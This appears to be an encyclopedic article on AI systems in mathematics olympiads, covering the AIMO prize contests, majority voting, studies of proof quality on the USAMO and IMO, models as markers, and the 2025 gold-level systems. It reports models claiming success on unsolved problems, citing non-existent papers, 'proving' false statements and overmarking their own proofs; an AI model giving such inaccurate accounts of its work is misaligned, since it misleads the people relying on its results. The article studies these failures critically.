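Few olympiad problems have a whole number as their answer, so the setters have to adapt them. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a sample problem from the second contest with the side lengths left blank. In a triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B meets AC at X. A circle passes through A, B and X, and Y is another point on the circle with CY = CX. The line XY meets BC at E. The solver must write the length BE as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and submit *m* + *n*. If BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, then BE = 702/49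 and the answer is 751. A program can also earn the mark without proving anything, by assigning coordinates to the points, measuring BE as roughly 14.3265 and looking for a simple fraction that fits.

### Numina and NVIDIA

The first contest ran from April to June 2024 and used problems from intermediate school competitions, which are easier than IMO problems. According to AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, the top five teams could share $253,952. A further prize of nearly $800,000 was for the first team to answer at least 47 of the 50 questions in both sets, and it would roll over to the next year if no team did. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

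Numina beat 1,160 other teams to win the first AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize. The team received $131,072, which Tao presented at the 2024 IMO in Bath, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. *The recent AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle*, a mailing-list post about an interview with the winners, reports that the team started from another group's open model and trained it in two steps. The model first learned to write out its reasoning in words, then to turn that reasoning into Python code, mostly using a library for symbolic algebra. The code did the calculations, where language models often make mistakes. Numina's system made 48 attempts at each problem, chose an answer by vote and scored 29, according to Nitarach (2026) in *Model Capability Dominates*, a study by an entrant in the third contest.

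For the second contest, the organisers promised 100 new problems at the level of national olympiads. In the announcement, quoted by Rute (2024) in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, they called the problems "AI hard", meaning that guesswork and brute calculation would not solve them. XTX Markets (2024) kept the 47-point rule and planned to give entrants much more computing power.

A team from NVIDIA won with a score of 34. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* recounts that the team's score on the public set had stopped improving in the last days, but the team still came first on the private set. The entry had five hours on four modest graphics processors, or six minutes a problem. Nitarach's summary of the entry lists 540,000 training problems and 64 attempts at each question. The team also developed GenSelect, a method in which a model compares several solutions and chooses the best.

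Closed models did far better on the same contest's problems. In March 2025 the organisers and OpenAI tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. According to Nitarach, commercial models solved all 50 problems when given enough computing power. The results don't compare model quality alone, because Kaggle entrants worked under fixed limits on hardware and time that did not apply to the commercial models. The organisers published their own account that September, under a headline about the shrinking gap between commercial and open models.

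### How voting works, and when it fails

Most entrants in the third contest had their program attempt each problem several times and submit the most common answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.69, which is Nitarach's estimate for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that many entrants used. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

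0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77,

and the chance that at least five out of nine are right is about 0.89. Voting often does better than this, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Three correct answers out of eight win the vote if the other five are all different.

Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. If a single attempt at a problem has a 50% chance of giving one tempting wrong answer and a 30% chance of being right, with the rest scattered among other answers, the right answer wins a vote among 100 attempts only about 1% of the time. Nakago (2026), a competitor from the Japanese company Sakana AI, used a simulation to make the same point in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*.

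Attempts by one model may also fail on the same problems, so they help less than independent attempts would. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, *N* attempts are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Nitarach tried to reduce this correlation by giving the attempts different instructions, such as starting from small cases or working backwards. Each program had five hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The scores below are from the leaderboard.

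| Model and instructions | Attempts per problem | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard instructions (average of 21 runs) | 8 | 39.3 |
| Five attempts standard, one each with three other strategies | 8 | 40 |
| Two attempts with each of the four | 8 | 38 |
| All starting from small cases | 8 | 37 |
| All working backwards | 8 | 39 |
| All identifying the type of problem first | 8 | 36 |
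| All writing code first (average of three runs) | 8 | 37.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, standard instructions (average of three runs) | 8 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, standard instructions | 32 | 26 |

The approach of writing code first scored 41 on its first run, which looked like a breakthrough, but it scored 38 and 34 on later runs. The standard program scored anywhere from 34 to 42 with identical settings, so differences of a point or two between single runs mean little. The eight-point gap between the two OpenAI models is much larger. Extra attempts did not help the smaller model, because each had less time and was less likely to be right.

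Size alone does not explain the gap. An NVIDIA model as large as gpt-oss-120b scored only 23, though it had just three attempts per problem. Nakago's team found it easy to improve models of about 20 billion parameters with further training, but very difficult to improve those above 100 billion with the data sets available to researchers.

Nitarach explains the failure of varied instructions by measuring the correlation between attempts, which was negative in all 19 cases. The measurement doesn't support this explanation, because the formula, applied to one problem at a time, gives −1/(*N* − 1) for any mix of right and wrong answers. With 4 of 8 attempts right, it gives (12/56 − 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ −0.143, and with 6 of 8 right, it gives (30/56 − 0.5625) / 0.1875, which is also −0.143. Nitarach's case against varied instructions therefore depends on the scores alone.

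### Right answers that lost the vote

The organisers gave gpt-oss-120b 20 attempts at each of the 50 private problems, and at least one attempt was right on about 45.5 of them, with a margin of error from 43 to 48. With 100 attempts, the figure was about 49. Nitarach's best run scored 42 and the average run 39.3, so always choosing the right answer from the program's attempts might have added several points. The exact gain is uncertain because it made only 8 attempts, and some right answers may never have been among them.

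A program with a few minutes per problem needs a quick way to check its answers, and Nakago described contest mathematics as "easy to guess, hard to verify". Some entrants had the model read its earlier attempts and write a better one, over several rounds. Another approach was to share the results of code between attempts.

### The third contest's result

The third contest began in late 2025 with a prize fund of $2.2 million, according to eFinancialCareers, and problems up to IMO difficulty. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on the Lean forum, reported that an open model had already answered 38 of 50 problems by 1 December. It also listed a first prize of $270,000 and a further $1,589,248 for reaching 47. More than 4,000 teams had entered when the contest ended in April 2026.

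The 46 that Nitarach recorded is the top leaderboard score, not the winner's final result. Nakago reported that nobody reached 47 and that the final ranking differed greatly from the leaderboard. The winning score was therefore at most 46.

Luck had a lot to do with the ranking. Nitarach estimated that one run of the standard program had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more. With 42 submissions, the number Nitarach had, the probability of getting such a score at least once would be 1 − 0.944⁴² ≈ 0.91. Nakago calculated that if 200 teams entered a program with erratic results, about four would reach 45. A steadier program with a higher average would have almost no chance of beating all of them. He suggested giving programs every problem at the start, because a program that receives them one at a time has to divide its time without information about the later ones.

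*Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, puts the year's awards at over $2.5 million. That is more than the entire prize fund, most of which depended on a score of 47, so the figure probably includes other prizes or money that was offered but not won.

### Proofs from fully open models

In June 2026 the organisers opened a contest much closer to the Grand Prize's design (AIMO Prize, 2026). It had six IMO-style problems, and experts marked the proofs. Entrants could build only on models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only open weights, such as gpt-oss-120b, did not qualify. Outsiders can search a fully open model's training data for the contest problems or similar ones. NII's notice lists Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University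 as winner of a "ProofPilot Prize", which may be the award for this contest.

### Can anyone claim the $5 million?

The Grand Prize appears to be unclaimed. The gold-level scores of July 2025 came from closed systems, which is close to the outcome Rute had imagined. NVIDIA's open 2026 system then reached gold level at the IMO with 30 marks, one above the cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* lists the system's model weights, training data, code and submitted proofs as public.

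NVIDIA's entry appears to meet most of the prize's published conditions. The system read the organisers' problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose, and official IMO graders marked them. It is unclear whether the entry meets the approved competition condition, because the AIMO Prize is separate from the IMO and the prize's organisers have not publicly ruled that an official IMO entry counts. In 2023 Buzzard expected XTX Markets to persuade the IMO to mark some computer entries, so the prize's organisers may have considered allowing such entries.

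Computing power could be another obstacle if the organisers wanted the system to repeat its score in their own contest. The 2026 run used about 4,800 processor-hours, while Nitarach's program had five hours on a single processor. The published terms of the Grand Prize set no limit on computing power, so Rute's 2023 question about resources remains open.

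## Correct answers without correct proofs

The AIMO progress contests give a program a point for the right number, whatever reasoning led to it. In spring 2025, two research groups had people read the reasoning of the best public models and found most of it wrong. Models that could beat nearly all human contestants on final answers earned only a few marks for proofs. By a year later, the best models had largely closed this gap.

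Much of the evidence comes from MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University. It tests models on new contests soon after the problems appear, so the solutions are unlikely to be in the training data. *MathArena* (2025) covers four US final-answer contests from spring 2025, on which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86 to 88%. One was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. All three models beat the 84% scored by the top 1% of human participants on it. The AIME is a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which, like the IMO, has six proof problems worth seven marks each. On the 2025 USAMO, the same three models earned 19% to 25% of the marks.

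### Marking the 2025 USAMO

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, began the USAMO test within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times. The prompt required all the steps, not just the result. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO publishes no marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own from solutions on an olympiad forum and practised on three problems from 2024. Two graders then marked each attempt independently, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers tested five of the eleven models later, with less complete anonymity.

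| Model | P1 | P4 | P5 | Total out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
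| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The seven weakest models wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, got full marks. The other four models earned nearly all their marks on P1 and P4, the two easiest problems. Three of those four were released after the contest. The group's papers are inconsistent about the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Petrov and colleagues count it as available before the problems were public, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, gives the best earlier model's score as just below 5%, which means it doesn't count Gemini as an earlier model. MathArena stopped marking new models on this contest in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

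The graders recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. Faulty logic was the most common, and o3-mini in particular often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models also tended to repeat one wrong strategy in all four attempts. On P3, a game that Alice can always win against Bob, most models argued that Bob wins. In all four of its attempts at P6, Gemini cited works that the graders could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. Models were strong at algebra, and all nine correct solutions among the 44 attempts at P4, a geometry problem, used long calculations with no geometric idea.

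Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models claimed to have done so in all but two attempts. In those two, both at P2, o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

### From a pattern to a proof

P5 shows how little a correct answer can be worth. It asked for all positive whole numbers *k* such that

(C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ) / (*n* + 1)

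is a whole number for every positive whole number *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, so for *n* = 3 the four values are 1, 3, 3 and 1.

Small cases quickly suggest the answer. For *n* = 2 the fraction is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for *k* = 1 to 4. Every odd *k* fails at *n* = 2, because 2ᵏ then leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. For even *k*, the first five values of *n* give integers in the cases tried, which are 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for *k* = 2, and 1, 6, 41, 362 and 3,542 for *k* = 4. The natural guess, that every even *k* works, is correct.

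The hard part is to prove that the pattern holds for all larger *n*. One proof takes each prime *p* that divides *n* + 1, lets *p*ᵉ be the highest power of *p* that divides *n* + 1, and defines *m* by *m* + 1 = (*n* + 1)/*p*. Each C(*n*, *i*) then differs from either C(*m*, ⌊*i*/*p*⌋) or its negative by a multiple of *p*ᵉ. Raising to an even power removes the sign. Each coefficient for *m* appears *p* times, so the sum for *n* differs from *p* times the sum for *m* by a multiple of *p*ᵉ. If *p*ᵉ⁻¹ divides the sum for *m*, then *p*ᵉ divides the sum for *n*. The same argument applies to *m*, and repeats until no factor of *p* is left. Doing this for every prime that divides *n* + 1 shows that *n* + 1 divides the sum.

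In one attempt QwQ, an open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly concluded that the expression is an integer for every *n* exactly when *k* is even. It then treated the problem as requiring a single boxed number and gave 2 as its final answer. Its four attempts at P5 averaged 0.0 marks. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answer to training, in which developers base the reward on a clearly marked final answer. The original DeepSeek-R1 abandoned the even-*k* pattern because of an arithmetic error. It checked *k* = 4 up to *n* = 6, then miscalculated the sum for *n* = 7 as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016 and ruled out 4.

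### The same gap on older problems

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of five models on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. The models were slightly older on the whole than those in the USAMO test, and none produced fully correct solutions more than 3.8% of the time. The seven evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or had doctoral-level training in a relevant field. On problems with a definite final answer, they assessed the answer and the argument separately.

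| Model | Final answer correct | Share of those with a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The last column probably rests on very few solutions, since 14.3% is one in seven and 12.5% is one in eight. The exact rates mean little, but the gap between the columns is too large to be due to chance. The shortlists had also been online for years, which should have helped the models. The models were more likely to generalise from examples or rely on trial and error when a problem asked for an answer, and more likely to invent facts or propose steps without justifying them when it asked only for a proof.

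Neither study shows that the models lacked the ideas. Epoch AI had argued in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what these problems require, and that minor improvements could be enough. It saw the summer's results as confirmation.

### Public models on the 2025 IMO

MathArena tested five public models on the IMO paper that July, and added GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in August. MathArena gave the models more help than in the USAMO test. For every problem, each model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winner. MathArena repeated the procedure four times and averaged the marks.

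| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| P3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| P5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| P6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total out of 42 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

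None of the public models reached the 19 marks needed for bronze. In the same month, official coordinators gave an unreleased version of Gemini 35 marks, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The public models got almost nothing on P2, the geometry problem that ByteDance's specialised solver had proved in two seconds.

The tournament helped a great deal. One grader read some of the unselected proofs and estimated that without selection the scores would have fallen below 10%, or about four marks. The grader also thought that some losing proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models were not simply choosing the best-written proof. But a knockout can eliminate a correct proof if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose exactly one of the 32 proofs is correct and the model picks it over a wrong one 80% of the time. The correct proof's chance of winning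 all five rounds is then 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

### Machines as markers

Careful human marking limits how many problems and models anyone can test. Petrov and colleagues therefore asked three models to mark the USAMO scripts, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. Two of the three, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave far too many marks. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 marks, while the human graders had given them 0.9.

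o4-mini came closer but favoured its relatives. It gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 marks more than the human graders did, and the other seven models 2.8 more. Mahdavi and colleagues set an easier task, showing a model one correct solution and one with an obvious fallacy and saying that exactly one was right. The five models chose correctly between 46% and 57% of the time, about as often as a coin.

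*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, published in November 2025, separately tests the abilities that these studies had found to be uneven. Its test suite, IMO-Bench, has one set of problems for short answers (IMO-AnswerBench), one for full proofs (IMO-ProofBench) and one for grading existing proofs (IMO-GradingBench). Frontier models still struggled with it, and most did not reliably support correct short answers with correct reasoning.

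The paper also introduces two automatic graders, checked against people. The answer grader is 98.9% accurate, and the proof grader's marks have a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with human experts' marks. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, so a grader that gave every proof two marks too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1. It could rank models well but would be no use for deciding whether a model had reached a gold-level score. The paper keeps human experts as the standard for high-stakes evaluation.

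### The 2026 USAMO

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes how MathArena combined both kinds of marking for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted marking schemes from reference solutions, and people then rewrote most of them heavily, partly because some did not allow small variations on a valid solution. The same model put all the proofs into a uniform format. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked them, and could run code to check calculations. If the three marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise each model read all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. MathArena took the lowest because language models usually mark too generously.

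People then reviewed every solution and changed few marks. Where they disagreed with the jury, small flaws in a marking scheme's wording had often misled it. The table shows the share of the 42 marks that each marker awarded.

| Marker | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
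| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Gemini and Claude each overmarked their own proofs by 11 or 12 percentage points. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because Gemini overmarked Claude's proofs by 19 points. The errors are largest where the proofs are worst, and the judges all agree about GPT-5.4's proofs, which had few flaws to miss. An automatic marker that works well on strong proofs may therefore fail on weak ones.

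The human review was not fully independent either. Reviewers could read the jury's explanations. For the two geometry problems, where many proofs contained pages of algebra, they assumed the jury had found every relevant error. This partly explains the close match in the table.

Even so, a score of 95.2% is 40 marks out of 42, and the best score in the 2025 test was 12.6. GPT-5.5 later reached 98.2%, about 41 marks, the highest score in the May 2026 paper. The model came out the month after the contest, so its developers could have seen the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 60.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME and a similar final-answer contest, so the strongest model no longer had the old gap between final answers and proofs.

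AI made similar progress at the Putnam, a US contest for undergraduates. Official markers graded AI entries to the December 2025 paper by the same rules as the best human scripts, knowing the entries came from AI but not from which model. An open-weight DeepSeek model, run with extra software to organise its work, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

Models continued to make false claims of success after their proofs improved. For another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, researchers alter true results from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then ask a model to prove them. A model scores well if its answer disputes the statement or acknowledges that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Olympiads cannot expose this weakness because the statements they ask contestants to prove are true.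 The instruction to prove a statement is part of the problem. When the researchers instead asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each statement was true or false, it correctly identified 61% of the false ones and 81% of the true ones.

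## The systems that reached gold level at the 2025 contest

In July 2025, when public models were still scoring below bronze level, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, with proofs written in prose. Harmonic, a US start-up, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, solved the same five with Lean provers, although ByteDance finished one of them late. Two researchers then reported that public models had also produced proofs of all five, but no system solved P6.

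| System | Received | Wrote | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Official text | Prose | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Official text | Prose | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance), at the deadline | Formal statements | Formal proofs | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| Seed-Prover, afterwards | Formal statements | Formal proofs | proof | proof | proof | proof | proof | none | no marks |
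| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Formal statements | Formal proofs | proof | proof | proof | proof | proof | none | no marks |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | Official text | Prose | proof | proof | proof | proof | proof | none | no marks |

IMO coordinators marked the entries from Google DeepMind and ByteDance, and OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. The table shows "proof" where the developers reported proofs but no marks.

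### Prose within the time limit

OpenAI's model worked without tools in two 4.5-hour sessions, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. The core team, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, described the project in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei had developed a technique for reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as proofs in prose. The three spent about two months on the final push, building on the work of other groups at OpenAI. Their model reasoned for hours, and the system ran several agents (instances of a model) in parallel. Brown declined to explain how the agents worked together.

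Few people at the company expected gold. About two months before the contest, a colleague told Brown that he would bet against it at two-to-one odds, which implies a probability below one third. On P6 the model used a lot of computing power and returned "no answer", whereas nearly every answer from the public models in the USAMO test had been presented as a successful solution. Wei called the style of the model's proofs "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them more readably but published the originals.

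Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe Google DeepMind's entry. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 a year earlier, the model read the official problem statements and finished its proofs within the contestants' time limit. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, wrote that the graders found most of its proofs easy to follow.

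### Lean with a draft in prose

Harmonic's Aristotle received problem statements that people had translated into Lean. For "determine" problems, a language model that could run code suggested candidate answers. The *Aristotle* paper describes a loop that alternates between prose and Lean:

1. A language model writes a proof in prose and rearranges it as a chain of lemmas, which are intermediate results with short proofs.
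2. The model translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean rejects.
3. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the problem itself, one step at a time.
4. If the problem remains unproved, the model receives a list of the lemmas that the search did and did not prove. It keeps the proved ones, writes new ones, and the loop repeats.

The search resembles AlphaProof's and works first on the hardest subgoal. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, so it can drop false goals early. If the problem remains unsolved, Harmonic retrains the model on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, so that progress on one draft can help with another. The contest version had more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the loop in parallel. Harmonic's description of the contest run does not include its duration.

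P3 concerned functions *f* on the positive whole numbers for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾. It asked for the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every such function. Aristotle introduced a useful idea that is not in the problem, the set S of primes *p* with *f*(*p*) > 1, and used it in several lemmas.

Setting *a* = *b* = *p* shows that *f*(*p*) divides *p*ᵖ, so if *p* is in S, *f*(*p*) is a power of *p*. For such a *p*, setting *a* = *p* shows that *p* divides *b* − *f*(*b*) for every *b*, because raising a number to a power of *p* does not change its remainder on division by *p* (Fermat's little theorem). If S is infinite, infinitely many primes divide *b* − *f*(*b*), so it must be 0 and *f*(*b*) = *b* for every *b*. Therefore *f*(*n*) can exceed *n* only if S is finite. One example has *f*(4) = 16, *f*(*n*) = 2 for all other even *n* and *f*(*n*) = 1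 for odd *n*. It shows that *c* is at least 4, and 4 is the correct answer.

On P4, translating the argument into Lean exposed a mistake. One of Aristotle's prose drafts contained the argument that a sequence of positive whole numbers would become strictly decreasing and therefore eventually constant, but a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. The draft had used "decreasing" for three different properties, and Aristotle had to separate them before the proof would pass Lean's check.

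ByteDance's Seed-Prover also received formal statements from people and candidate answers from another language model. It writes a whole Lean proof at once, reads Lean's error messages and revises. This feedback saves a lot of computing. According to the *Seed-Prover* paper, the model solved P2 of the 2022 IMO with a budget equivalent to at most 256 separate proofs when it could revise, but needed 8,192 when it could not.

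For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first proposes about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem involves an unknown function, for example, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each one, which yields several thousand proven facts over a few days. It then uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof. Facts that it proved in only a few of its attempts often turned out to be crucial.

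Seed-Prover solved P5 in less than a day and P3 and P4 in three days each (ByteDance Seed, 2025). By the deadline of 18 July, it had only a correct construction for P1, which earned two marks. The full proof took four more days and would have raised the total to 35.

Although P1 and P4 are meant to be easy, each took about 4,000 lines of Lean, twice as many as P3, partly because some facts that are obvious to a person are awkward to state formally. For example, a typical human proof of P1 uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. Aristotle avoided the geometry with an algebraic argument about permutations.

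### A loop around public models

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all of which were available to the public. Their pipeline is a fixed series of prompts to one model, with web search, code and all other tools switched off:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigor above the final answer and to admit when the solution is only partial.
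2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. A new prompt tells it to act as a marker and list the faults without repairing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks a proof.
4. It revises the solution. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to be clearer. Then it marks the solution again.
5. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks.

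The second step, a review of the first draft, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro more room to reason. The model can use at most 32,768 tokens, or word fragments, to reason about one request, and it almost always ran out while writing the draft. The review gave it another 32,768.

The five checks reduce the number of bad proofs that get through. The hypothetical verifier from the first section accepted 95% of correct proofs and 10% of bad ones. With five independent checks, it would pass 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of correct proofs but only 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, of the bad ones. Real checks by the same model are less effective than this, because a model that misses a gap once will often miss it again.

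Huang and Yang report solutions to P1 through P5 with each of the three models. MathArena had let the models choose the best of 32 attempts, and by the figures that Huang and Yang cite, they scored between 9 and 16 marks. (The nine is for Grok 4, which has five in MathArena's own paper.)

The comparison is not quite fair. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline "some number of times" to get a correct solution, and their evidence is the published proofs, not marks from independent graders. They first solved P1 and P2 with hints to use induction and coordinate geometry, and later solved both without hints, using more computation. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data could have included the solutions.

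Independent tests of the pipeline gave mixed results. MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had released their code. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. Google DeepMind reported a harder test in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, in which human experts marked proofs for 30 problems, equivalent to five olympiad papers. Eighteen were new, six were altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems and six were from the 2025 USAMO.

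| System | 400 short-answer problems | All 30 proof problems | The 18 new proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | not tested | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the public version | 71.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Deep Think, the IMO version | 80.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

The pipeline added less than two percentage points on the new problems, so its five solutions at the IMO may have depended on many attempts at fairly accessible problems. Even so, they suggest that public models could already find much of the mathematics and mainly needed help finishing and checking proofs.

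### General methods, mathematical preparation

Many people took the July results as a victory for general-purpose models over specialized engineering. Wei, as quoted by Willison, had written that OpenAI's result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but from general advances in reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Brown, who had spent years on programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, told Sequoia Capital that with AI advancing so fast, building another system for a single task was not the best use of time. When the IMO invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the contest, the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

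Asher (2025) opened *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, by listing the model's lack of focus on the IMO as one of its notable features. Andy Jiang replied that he found this hard to believe without clear evidence. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, also used general techniques but became a Go specialist. He would accept the claim if OpenAI published its methods.

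Brown wrote after the contest that OpenAI had spent several months collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data, which it would also use for future models. This is compatible with Wei's statement, since a general method can use mathematical data. But it means the model had substantial preparation in mathematics, even if nobody had built it for the IMO.

Google DeepMind described its additions more openly. It trained the model further on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. In a blog post with the same title as Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison contrasts these additions with OpenAI's claim that it had not optimized its model for the IMO. Luong and Lockhart also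 thank 50 experts by name for data and evaluations.

Neither company said how much computing power it had used, how many attempts ran in parallel or how its system chose the proofs it submitted. Google DeepMind did not explain whether Gemini looked up the curated solutions while it worked or had them in its instructions. David Michael Roberts raised the question of energy in Asher's thread, since the energy used in nine hours of computing depends on the number of machines.

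*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, published four months later, showed that the preparation had been more specific than the announcement suggested. Google DeepMind had built the IMO-level short-answer and proof tests in the table, and they "played a crucial role" in developing the model. Experts had graded many internal models' solutions to the 30 proof problems, and 1,000 of those graded solutions became a test set for automatic graders.

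The IMO version's 65.7% equals an average of 27.6 marks on a 42-mark paper, which is below the gold cutoff in every year from 2022 to 2025. On the new problems alone, the average was 25.7. The model scored well below the 35 marks it earned at the contest, even though it had an advantage on this test because its developers had used the problems to guide their work. This fits Epoch AI's view that the 2025 paper was unusually favorable to AI.

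### Evidence from other contests

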